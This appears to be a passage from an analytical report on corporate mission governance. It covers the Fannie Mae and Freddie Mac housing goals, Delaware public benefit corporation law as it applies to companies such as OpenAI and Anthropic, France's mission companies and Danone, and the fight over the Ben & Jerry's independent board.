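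Bolotnyy (2014), in *The Government-Sponsored Enterprises and the Mortgage Crisis*, applied the same kind of test to purchases from 1996 to 2002 and to the tracts that became eligible in 2005 and 2006. He too found a small effect, and concluded that this challenges the belief that the goals led the companies to supply much more credit to high-risk borrowers.

That belief had become central to a political argument after the housing market collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, reported in January 2011. Its majority concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause. It also concluded that the housing goals had contributed only marginally to the companies' risky purchases, which they had made mainly to gain market share and profit. It pointed out that their loans performed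 far better than those Wall Street had packaged. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of the companies' loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of loans in private securities.

Peter Wallison, a commissioner from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in a dissent that the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy. He blamed the goals and other federal policies for 27 million subprime and otherwise risky loans, half of all American mortgages. As the goals rose, he said, the companies could meet them only by accepting smaller down payments and weaker credit, and their competition for such borrowers lowered standards across the market. His count relied on the work of Edward Pinto, a former Fannie Mae executive, who defined risky loans much more broadly than the industry did. Three other commissioners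 also dissented, but they rejected single-cause explanations.

The neighbourhood studies do not fully rebut Wallison's argument. If the goals lowered standards everywhere, lending would have risen on both sides of the line, and a comparison across it would not show the increase. Bhutta also studied only one goal, and he notes that the two based on borrowers' incomes may have been harder to meet. He also could not trace loans that the companies acquired through private securities. They bought $221 billion of these securities in 2005, compared with $951 billion of mortgages bought directly.

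The timing is harder for Wallison to explain. In the tracts that first qualified in 2005, Bhutta's data indicate that the companies directly bought about 45% of eligible loans in 2001 and 2002, but only 24% in 2005 and 2006. Their share fell just as HUD was raising the goals and lending was at its most reckless. Subprime lending did not jump at the eligibility cutoff in those years either. The majority's view of the goals fits this evidence better, though the evidence does not settle whether the goals added to the companies' own losses. Freddie Mac said in 2008 that its losses could have been lower if it had not had to balance them against its housing goals. Bhutta replies that goals can give a company a convenient "excuse" to take risks that it finds profitable anyway.

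### Lobbying, rescue and government control

The 1992 law split supervision between HUD, which oversaw the companies' mission, and a new office within HUD, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which oversaw their finances. OFHEO was weak by design. The law fixed a low minimum for the capital the companies had to hold against losses, and Congress controlled the office's budget even though the companies paid for it.

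The companies worked to keep their regulator, OFHEO, weak. In a 2006 report on accounting manipulation at Fannie Mae, OFHEO described how the company's lobbyists had tried to get Congress to withhold part of the office's budget until it got a new director. In 2005 a Senate committee approved a bill for a stronger regulator, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Associated Press later revealed that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against the bill. According to the Commission, the two companies spent $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008.

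Their mission helped them in these fights. As Bhutta observes, meeting well-publicised official goals made the companies look useful to the public and helped justify their privileges. Those privileges were worth far more to shareholders than the goals cost them. A company in that position wants goals it can visibly meet and a regulator that won't look closely at how it met them.

HUD kept raising the goals and eventually restricted the reversible deals, so it was not simply serving the companies. Still, its handling of 2002 and 2003 is what one would expect when a regulator and the firms it supervises both prefer a passing score. The goals did change conduct, which is more than anyone can show for most purpose clauses, but the change was a few per cent, in the places where it cost the companies least. Because the goals were precise, HUD could check whether the companies had met them, but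 Freddie Mac could also work out exactly which loans to acquire temporarily for the year-end count. A regulator for AI companies' purposes would face the same difficulty with any score that it could check.

In July 2008 Congress created a stronger regulator, FHFA, to oversee both the companies' mission and their finances. By then the companies were close to failing. On 6 September FHFA put them into conservatorship, which gave it the powers of their directors and shareholders. The Treasury agreed to cover their losses, as investors had expected it to do even without a written guarantee. In exchange it received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the companies' ordinary shares. The companies drew about $190 billion and have since paid the Treasury considerably more in dividends.

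The conservatorship was supposed to be temporary but is still in force. In June 2026 President Trump said he was still considering a public share offering (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). By October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to be dealing with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The following month, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) treated the effort as having collapsed. Bose George, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, had already warned that the 2028 election would leave little time for it in 2027 (Finkelstein, 2026, *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years*).

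The housing goals still apply even though the companies are no longer independent. FHFA's *2026-2028 Enterprise Housing Goals* (2025) restates that the companies have "an affirmative obligation" by law to help finance affordable housing while earning a reasonable return. The rule cut the target for home-purchase loans to low-income families from 25% to 21%, and the one for very low-income families from 6% to 3.5%. It did not change the targets for apartment buildings. Supporters expected the cuts to help middle-income borrowers and reduce distortions in the market, while housing advocates objected that poorer borrowers would lose support.

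Enforcement has become more discretionary too. FHFA can lower a goal if a company asks and market conditions justify it, and it can choose whether to require a housing plan from a company that misses a feasible goal. It set the new home-purchase targets below the share it forecasts for the whole market, so if the forecast is right, a company that buys a cross-section of the market's loans will pass. FHFA also controls both companies as their conservator and will decide whether they have met the targets.

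## Benefit corporations outside AI, in the United States and France

A benefit corporation chooses its own purpose and, unlike Fannie Mae, gets no cheap credit or tax break in return. The form came from B Lab, a nonprofit that drafted a model statute and pressed state legislatures to adopt it. Maryland was the first to do so, in 2010. According to *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020), by 2020 some version of the law existed in 38 states, and founders had formed more than 10,000 companies under these laws.

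*A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) distinguishes the benefit corporation, which follows B Lab's model, from the public benefit corporation (PBC), which came later. Delaware created its PBC in 2013. B Lab also certifies companies as "B Corps", but this private label gives directors no legal powers or duties.

### What Delaware's statute requires of directors

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name at least one specific public benefit in its purpose clause. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, economic, medical, religious or technological, among other kinds, so almost any business can name one that fits what it already does.

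Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' profit, the interests of the people affected and the named benefit, but sets no minimum for any of them. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose a PBC runs hospitals, names rural health as its public benefit, and has a rural clinic that loses $5 million a year. A board that studies the figures passes the test whether it closes the clinic or keeps it open. A stockholder could win only by showing that the directors had not informed themselves, had a personal interest in the outcome, or had made a decision that no sensible person would defend.

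The clinic's patients could not sue, because under section 365 the public benefit clause gives directors no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the benefit. Directors whose wealth depends on the share price may also decide how much profit to give up, because owning the company's stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest in these decisions.

Directors also face little personal financial risk. Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance is neither disloyal nor in bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate says otherwise. If a company has adopted the usual shield, a successful plaintiff could normally expect at most a court order changing the decision.

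Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. Unless the certificate or bylaws require more, the company need not publish the report or have anyone outside check it.

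### The price of a lawsuit

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to listed companies worth more than $100 million.

OpenAI is not listed. In November 2026, Reuters reported on a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). At that valuation, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $25 billion. An investor who bought all $11 billion of the stock sold so far in the round would own less than 1%, and that stake alone would not entitle them to sue.

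The cost of a 2% stake has risen with OpenAI's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing, in which the nonprofit valued its equity in the company at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, not counting rights to further shares. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said the nonprofit held about 26% of the company. Based on these figures, the company was worth roughly $540 billion, and a 2% stake would have cost about $11 billion. The nonprofit itself could easily meet the threshold, but it already controls the company and has little reason to sue it.

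Anthropic came under the rule for listed companies on 19 November 2026, when it began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The threshold for its stockholders fell from 2% of the company, worth $30 billion at that value, to a combined $2 million, or about 0.00013%. This is a 15,000-fold drop. OpenAI's threshold would fall 12,500-fold if it listed at its November valuation.

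Going public therefore allows far more people to sue, although critics usually see it as a threat to a company's mission. Someone suing on the company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the board made the decision, so a campaign group cannot wait for a reckless product launch and then buy stock in order to sue. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the board failed the lenient test in section 365. The right to sue isn't limited to supporters of the mission, so an investor with the same $2 million of stock can argue that the board spends too much on safety and gives too little weight to stockholders' interests.

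Section 367's stock-ownership requirement covers "any other type of action" to enforce the balance, so on its face it bars Delaware's attorney general from bringing such an action without owning stock. The attorney general can still sue over acts outside a company's powers or ask a court to revoke an abused charter, but neither remedy suits a complaint that a board gave the public too little weight.

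### Joining and leaving

Delaware at first made it hard to become a PBC. An existing company needed the approval of 90% of its stock, and dissenters could demand appraisal, which required the company to buy their shares at a fair value set by a court. According to the law firm WSGR, legislators reduced the required vote to two-thirds and ended appraisal rights for listed companies in 2015, then dropped the two-thirds requirement and appraisal rights for all companies in 2020.

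The 2020 amendments made it just as easy for a PBC to give up its status. Doing so had required a two-thirds vote and now requires only a majority of the outstanding shares, as Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. The same reduction applies to mergers that turn PBC shares into ordinary ones. The board must also agree, but the stockholders elect its members.

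The change was sensible in that investors hesitate to enter a structure they cannot leave, and easier exit may have persuaded more companies to try the form. But it also means that the statute does little to protect a company's mission. Shareholders, whom the public benefit is supposed to restrain, can vote to remove it, while the people who receive the benefit have no vote. A company that wants more protection has to write it into its own certificate, such as by requiring a larger majority to amend the purpose clause. OpenAI's certificate goes even further on safety and security, though two attorneys general had to insist on it.

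### Stricter laws, widely ignored

B Lab's model law requires more of companies than Delaware's statute does. The table compares the two, using the statute and *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015).

| | Delaware PBC | Model benefit corporation law |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits, named by the company | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole |
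| Report | At least every two years | Every year |
| Readers | Stockholders | Stockholders and the public |
| Measure of success | Standards the board adopts | A third party's standard |
| Who may sue | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company if that is less | Shareholders, with a 2% minimum in later versions |

Under the model law, a company must also report what went wrong. *Preparation of Annual Benefit Report*, a section of New Hampshire law, requires a description of "any circumstances that have hindered" the public benefit. B Lab told Murray that it considered Delaware's reporting rules too weak. But even under the model law, the public can read the report but cannot sue, and directors are exempt from damages for failing to produce a benefit. The model law's general purpose is also vaguer than a specific one. A judge would find it easier to decide whether a company had supplied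 eyeglasses to poor villages than whether it had improved society and the environment as a whole.

Unlike Delaware, Nevada gives its attorney general independent standing to sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, according to a comparison of AI companies' governance by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Elon Musk's AI company xAI registered in Nevada before giving up its benefit status. An official who can sue without owning stock fills the largest gap in Delaware's law, although he would still need a purpose definite enough to enforce.

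Murray tested whether companies obeyed the reporting rules. In July 2014 he looked for the reports of every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These were the only states whose laws had been in force long enough and whose records gave formation dates free of charge. He began with 123 companies and removed 23 that had closed, merged or become inactive. He searched the websites of the 76 that had one and wrote to the other 24, contacting them all within a week so that companies would not hear about the study and rush to produce reports.

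He had guessed that 30% to 60% would comply, but only eight of the 100 active companies had a report. Of the companies without a website, 22 never replied and two said they had not written one. Excluding those 22 raises the rate only to about 10%. One founder explained that her company was still in "pilot mode without revenue", apparently unaware that the law made no exception for such companies.

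These were mostly small, young companies, and the sample is more than a decade old, so we can infer little from the figure about how a large listed PBC behaves today, but we can learn something about enforcement. The duty to report was precise, cheap to meet and easy for an outsider to check, and most companies ignored it because nobody with the right to sue had a reason to do so. Murray points out that even a customer with a company's written admission could not have sued the company.

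### What investors made of the form

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that investors did not avoid companies that promise to weigh other things against profit. The study covered every Delaware PBC that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. The 295 companies raised more than $2.5 billion, or about $8.5 million each on average. Ordinary venture capital firms, which owe their own investors a return, supplied much of the money. They invested in PBCs at similar stages to conventional start-ups, but in slightly smaller amounts.

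PBCs that sold to consumers raised more money on average than the others. This could be because companies used the form for "purpose washing", that is, to look virtuous to customers while pursuing profit as usual, or because real commitment attracts customers. The funding data cannot distinguish between these explanations. According to the study, PBC status was a secondary factor for investors, who tolerated the wider purpose as long as a profit motive remained. The study did not examine what the companies did with the money they raised.

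Dorff and colleagues have described the duty of a PBC's directors in both of the ways that Anthropic has. In a 2019 summary of the research, they wrote that directors are "permitted" to consider purposes other than profit, but in the published article they wrote that directors are "required" to.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon were more sceptical. They read the purpose clauses of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague to have legal force, or even to let an observer judge whether the company was keeping to its mission. They also objected that a PBC's stockholders, like those of an ordinary company, elect the board and can sell their shares, so the company's commitment is only as strong as their willingness to pay for it. The statute also makes directors harder to sue than those of an ordinary corporation. In their view, choosing the PBC form signals good intentions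 but imposes hardly any obligation.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public as a certified B Corp and said that it intended to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). After it missed earnings targets, activist shareholders intervened, and it dropped both the certification and the plan. Because Etsy never became a PBC, its case shows how strong shareholder pressure can be, but not whether a PBC would have withstood it.

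*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* studies 359 corporate charters. It covers all 19 PBCs that had ever traded publicly, except those involving shell companies known as SPACs, and matches each with twenty ordinary companies of similar size and age from the same state. Some PBCs had added several provisions to reinforce their public commitments, some had added none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms knew the PBC form well were more likely to add such provisions, so weak commitments may be partly due to inexperienced lawyers as well as insincere founders. However, the study only counts provisions, which can go untested for years.

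### Veeva, Lemonade and Warby Parker

In February 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. Investors gave up very little, because the new purpose seems to rule out few, if any, profitable decisions. Veeva's stated benefits are to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs where it operates, and a successful software company does both in the ordinary course of business.

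Lemonade, an insurer, has a more specific clause, which makes charitable giving a core feature of its products. Customers choose a charity, and Lemonade donates part of any premiums left after claims and its own fee. In 2021 it gave away about $2.3 million and lost about $241 million. A company losing that much could have found other uses for the money, but the donations were only about one hundredth of the loss. Lemonade also presented the scheme to customers as a reason to trust it, since it would have less to gain from refusing their claims. The scheme did not deter investors, and the shares rose 139% on their first day of trading in 2020.

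The eyewear company Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for each pair it sells. It continued to do so through years of losses, and had distributed millions of pairs by the time it went public in 2021. Of the three companies, it has the best claim to have borne a substantial cost for its stated purpose. But it began the programme in 2010, three years before Delaware created the PBC, and made it central to its advertising from the start. The founders adopted a legal form that matched what they were already doing, as the owners of craigslist might have done if the form had been available.

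None of these companies is known to have made a decision that its directors would have refused to make in an ordinary corporation. This is weak evidence that the law has no effect, because boards make such decisions in private and a director who gives up profit doesn't have to say which statute allowed it. Still, no clear example has emerged in seven years of venture funding and a series of stock market listings.

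### A permission, and what it is worth

Defenders of the form usually reply that critics misunderstand its purpose, which is to let directors sacrifice profit, not to compel them to. A founder who wants to refuse a lucrative but harmful contract needs protection from stockholders who would sue her, and section 365 provides it. On this view, judges have no good way to decide how much profit a cleaner river is worth. If courts could try, directors would spend their time defending themselves, and few would agree to serve. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a contribution to a symposium on the form, adds that boards which take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit.

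The statute's permission to put the public first adds less than it seems to, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide latitude. PBC status helps mainly when directors cannot honestly justify sacrificing profit as a way to create long-term value for stockholders. It also helps only directors who want to use it. Stockholders choose those directors, so the permission may have little effect once the founders have sold their shares. At OpenAI and Anthropic, who elects the board therefore matters more than how the balancing duty is worded.

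Courts have given almost no guidance on how a PBC's board must balance the interests it serves. In 2021 Dorff and colleagues named the lack of case law as one of the form's main drawbacks, and as of late 2026 no court appears to have ruled that a PBC's board struck the balance wrongly. People harmed by a PBC have had to rely on other laws. In 2021, for example, buyers of eggs from Vital Farms, a listed PBC, sued the company, alleging that it misled consumers about its treatment of hens, a claim they could have brought against any egg producer.

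### France's mission company

France went further in 2019 with the PACTE law, a law on business growth. It changed the Civil Code so that the managers of every French company must consider the social and environmental effects of its activity. It also allowed a company to state a *raison d'être*, or reason for being, in its articles, and created a stricter optional status, the *société à mission*, or mission company.

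The Commercial Code requires a company that wants this status to put a reason for being and specific social and environmental objectives in its articles. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors the objectives and reports every year to the shareholders' meeting. It can demand any document it needs. An independent outside body, in practice often an audit firm, verifies whether the company is meeting its objectives, normally every two years, and the company must publish that body's opinion. Small companies can appoint a single mission officer instead of a committee.

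Unlike a Delaware PBC, a French mission company cannot rely on its own assessment; an outside body must also check whether it has met its objectives. French law also lets more people go to court than Delaware law does. If the outside body finds that the company has missed an objective, or if the company breaks the rules on supervision, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can bring a case. The judge can order the company to stop calling itself a mission company, and can fine it until it obeys, but cannot order it to pursue its mission. The threat of losing the title may not deter a company whose managers no longer care about its purpose.

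### Danone and the dismissal of Emmanuel Faber

Danone, the maker of Activia yoghurt and Evian water, was the law's most prominent test. At its annual meeting on 26 June 2020, shareholders cast more than 99% of their votes for making it a mission company, the first on the French stock market's main index. Its new articles stated the aim of bringing health through food to as many people as possible and set objectives on health, the environment, its employees and inclusive growth. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the mission committee. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

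The pandemic hurt sales of bottled water in restaurants and to people travelling, and Danone's shares lost about a quarter of their value in 2020, while those of its rival Nestlé barely changed. In November, five months after the vote, Faber announced a reorganisation that would cut up to 2,000 jobs. The articles included a commitment to employees but did not specify how many Danone would employ, and the mission committee had no power to block the plan.

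Two investment firms then pressed for Faber's removal. Bluebell Capital, which held a small stake, complained that he had not properly balanced shareholder returns with sustainability. Artisan Partners, which said it held about 3%, wanted a new chief executive and the sale of weaker brands. On 1 March 2021 the board announced that Faber would step down as chief executive once it had found a successor, but would stay on as chairman. That did not satisfy the critics, and two weeks later the board removed him from both posts.

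The evidence is mixed on whether Emmanuel Faber's removal as Danone's chief executive proves that investors will not tolerate a company with a mission, as many commentators claimed. Danone had trailed its competitors for years before it changed its articles, directors were divided over his reorganisation, and neither investment firm asked shareholders to revoke the new status. On the other hand, nearly all shareholders had voted for the mission when it cost them nothing, and some of them turned against its main advocate within a year of the share price falling. The legal mission gave the board a reason to be patient with Faber but did not require it to be, and the board removed him.

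The law protected the text of Danone's mission. When the board dismissed Faber, it said it still stood by the mission, the committee continued its work, and the company kept its status under his successor, Antoine de Saint-Affrique. Amending a French company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so an investor who wanted to drop the mission would have faced a harder task than under Delaware's present rules. The board, however, needed only its own vote to replace the person who interpreted the mission.

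A decision in the United States a few months later showed how much freedom that interpretation leaves companies. Danone's American subsidiary was itself a PBC, one of the largest in the country, and owned the organic milk brand Horizon. In August 2021 Horizon told 89 farms in the north-eastern states, most of them small, that it would stop buying their milk the following year because collecting it cost too much. After protests from farmers and politicians, Danone extended the contracts by six months and offered payments to ease the transition, but did not reverse the decision. The farmers were clearly among "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", whose interests the subsidiary's directors had to weigh. But the directors owed them no duty under section 365, and under section 367 only a stockholder could have sued, which meant Danone, the subsidiary's owner.

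## Ben & Jerry's and other companies with a protected mission

Danone's board could dismiss Faber because directors normally control a company's mission, and shareholders choose the directors. Some founders have tried to prevent this by appointing mission guardians, who are not chosen by investors and can override them. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's did this when it sold itself to the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000. Its guardians remained in place for twenty-five years, then lost their seats over a few weeks.

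### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a class of shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were showing interest. Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Vermont law, unlike Delaware's, did not require the directors to put shareholders first, which let them bargain for the company's social mission as well as its price.

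Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's and accepted an eleven-seat board. Nine seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the nine asked it to in writing. The merger agreement and related documents divided power as follows.

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Social mission and the integrity of the brand | The board had "primary responsibility" |
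| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a decision that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finances, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The purpose was fairly specific. The company's articles called its mission "progressive, nonpartisan", and the documents listed eleven priorities, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. The mission's objectives could change if they stayed consistent with its history.

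Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said that perpetuity set the deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." He is quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the foundation filed jointly with the company's former independent directors.

For two decades Unilever and the directors settled their differences in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say they kept Unilever from switching to cheaper ingredients. They also say that in 2008 they objected to a plan to close the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped it. If so, this is a clearer case of a purpose changing a costly decision than any from the benefit corporations, because Unilever gave up a saving it wanted when directors it could not dismiss objected. However,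 this account comes from the directors' own lawsuit, and Unilever may have had other reasons to keep the factory open.

### The decision on sales in the West Bank

Since the late 1980s an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence in Israel and in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. From about 2014 activists pressed the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales in the settlements. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan for this. Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so he could hardly supply Tel Aviv but not the settlements.

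On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its licence agreement in Israel when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. The board could refuse a licence, but it did not control the company's website or the staff who would have had to find another way to sell ice cream in Israel.

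At least half a dozen American states, acting under laws against boycotting Israel, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, a licensee facing the loss of his licence, sued Unilever, as did some of its shareholders. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him ownership of the rights he needed to run the business permanently in Israel and the West Bank, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand.

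The board sued Unilever the following month for breaking the merger agreement, and they settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would select, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In a later amendment, Unilever agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or directly on the farmers who grow them.

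The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later alleged that Unilever had also blocked a post criticising Donald Trump and forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denies censoring the company and says that Stever resigned voluntarily.

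### How the independent directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change, but within about ten days of the separation it amended the subsidiary's bylaws. The amendments limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. They also required every director to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, and by late January 2026 only the two company appointees were left.

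The merger agreement still barred the owner from removing an independent director unless the others asked. Magnum said that it had removed nobody and that the directors had become ineligible under lawful rules. In a statement in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, the company called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The former directors reply that disqualifying sitting directors amounts to removing them, and that most of those who left had served less than nine years.

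On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026), but the agreement's exhaustive list of the board's powers did not include suing for the company.

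The drafters of the 2000 agreement thought carefully about who would guard the mission but much less about who could sue over a breach. The directors had "primary responsibility" for the mission but could not enforce it in the company's name. This became a problem only when Unilever, which had preferred to negotiate, became willing to fight.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation, which had received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the company had appointed them improperly and that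 the question was whether it would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A spokesperson answered that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement called for. The new directors may be as stubborn as the old ones, but knowing how their predecessors left could make them more cautious.

Mittal has separately sued both companies for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accuses her of abusive conduct and fostering a toxic culture, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported in September.

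### Whether guardians can do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, business partners and employees with shares all push a company towards profit. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it has no agreed measure of benefit to society to tie a guardian's pay to. Guardians therefore have no incentive to pursue the mission well, and nobody can dismiss them for doing it badly, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".

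They warn of "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They call the chance of this "Ben & Jerry's risk" and see a second instance in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. They recommend a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of stockholders end the guardians' role. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

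The harm to Unilever's investors is harder to measure than the paper suggests. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results and warned that rising commodity prices would cut its margins. They also mention its chief executive's retirement, which followed a failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The pension funds did sell because of the boycott, but the New York fund's $111 million of stock was less than 0.1% of Unilever, and somebody else bought the shares. The lawsuits and the years of management time spent on the dispute are more certain harms.

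Whether the directors damaged their mission depends on what the mission was. They wanted the ice cream out of the settlements, and Zinger can now sell it there permanently, so they failed at what they set out to do. But Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was never part of the company's historical mission and was not "nonpartisan", as the company's articles required. If so, the directors failed at something outside the purpose they were meant to protect, and Zinger's legal settlement did not reverse the sustainability and fair-trade work that the documents did list. Even by their own standard, the directors did not fail entirely, since Ben & Jerry's said after the transfer that it would no longer profit from sales in Israel.

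Only three companies meet the definition, and at one of them, Anthropic, investors can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter exclude companies whose missions suit their investors, which is reasonable in a study of conflict, but it leaves two crises and no good way to estimate how often such boards fail. One of the two companies, Ben & Jerry's, had gone twenty years without a public fight before its directors clashed with its owner over the West Bank, a dispute that would have been hard to foresee in 2000. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well for a long time, or even indefinitely, but base their argument on the difficulty of predicting who will hold the seats decades later.

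*Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 article in Washington University's law review, blames the parent company. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is exposed to "an unchecked parent corporation" with different motives, and that the law should impose duties resembling fiduciary duties on the parent. Much of this argument is persuasive. The board never controlled operations, so Unilever could defeat the boycott by selling the Israeli business, and its chief executive could rewrite the board's announcement. Directors who can only object and make statements are likely to do both often.

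Weak powers cannot fully explain why the Ben & Jerry's board failed, because OpenAI's board had full legal control of its company in 2023 and also failed. A guardian's legal right to decide has little effect if the people needed to carry out the decision refuse, and both boards depended on people who did not accept their decisions. Unilever held the assets and the payroll at Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave.

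A kill switch would not have solved the problem at Ben & Jerry's either. Unilever owned all the shares, so it alone would have decided any investor vote and could have dismissed the board as soon as they disagreed. Magnum eventually achieved much the same result by changing the bylaws. A kill switch protects a mission only where ownership is divided among enough investors that a large majority is hard to assemble.

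### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Mission guardians have controlled some large companies, including the American chocolate maker Hershey, for generations with little trouble from investors. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of Hershey's votes and pays for a school that Milton Hershey founded for poor children. The trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. But their duty is to fund the school, and they have more to spend on it when the company earns more. Fried and Reiter point out that trustees who appointed directors willing to give up profit for other causes would breach that duty. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first.

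The only major fight over Hershey's control began in July 2002, when the trustees announced that they planned to sell the controlling stake so that the school would no longer depend on a single company. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would harm the town of Hershey, and he won a temporary court order blocking it. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including about $850 million belonging to the trust.

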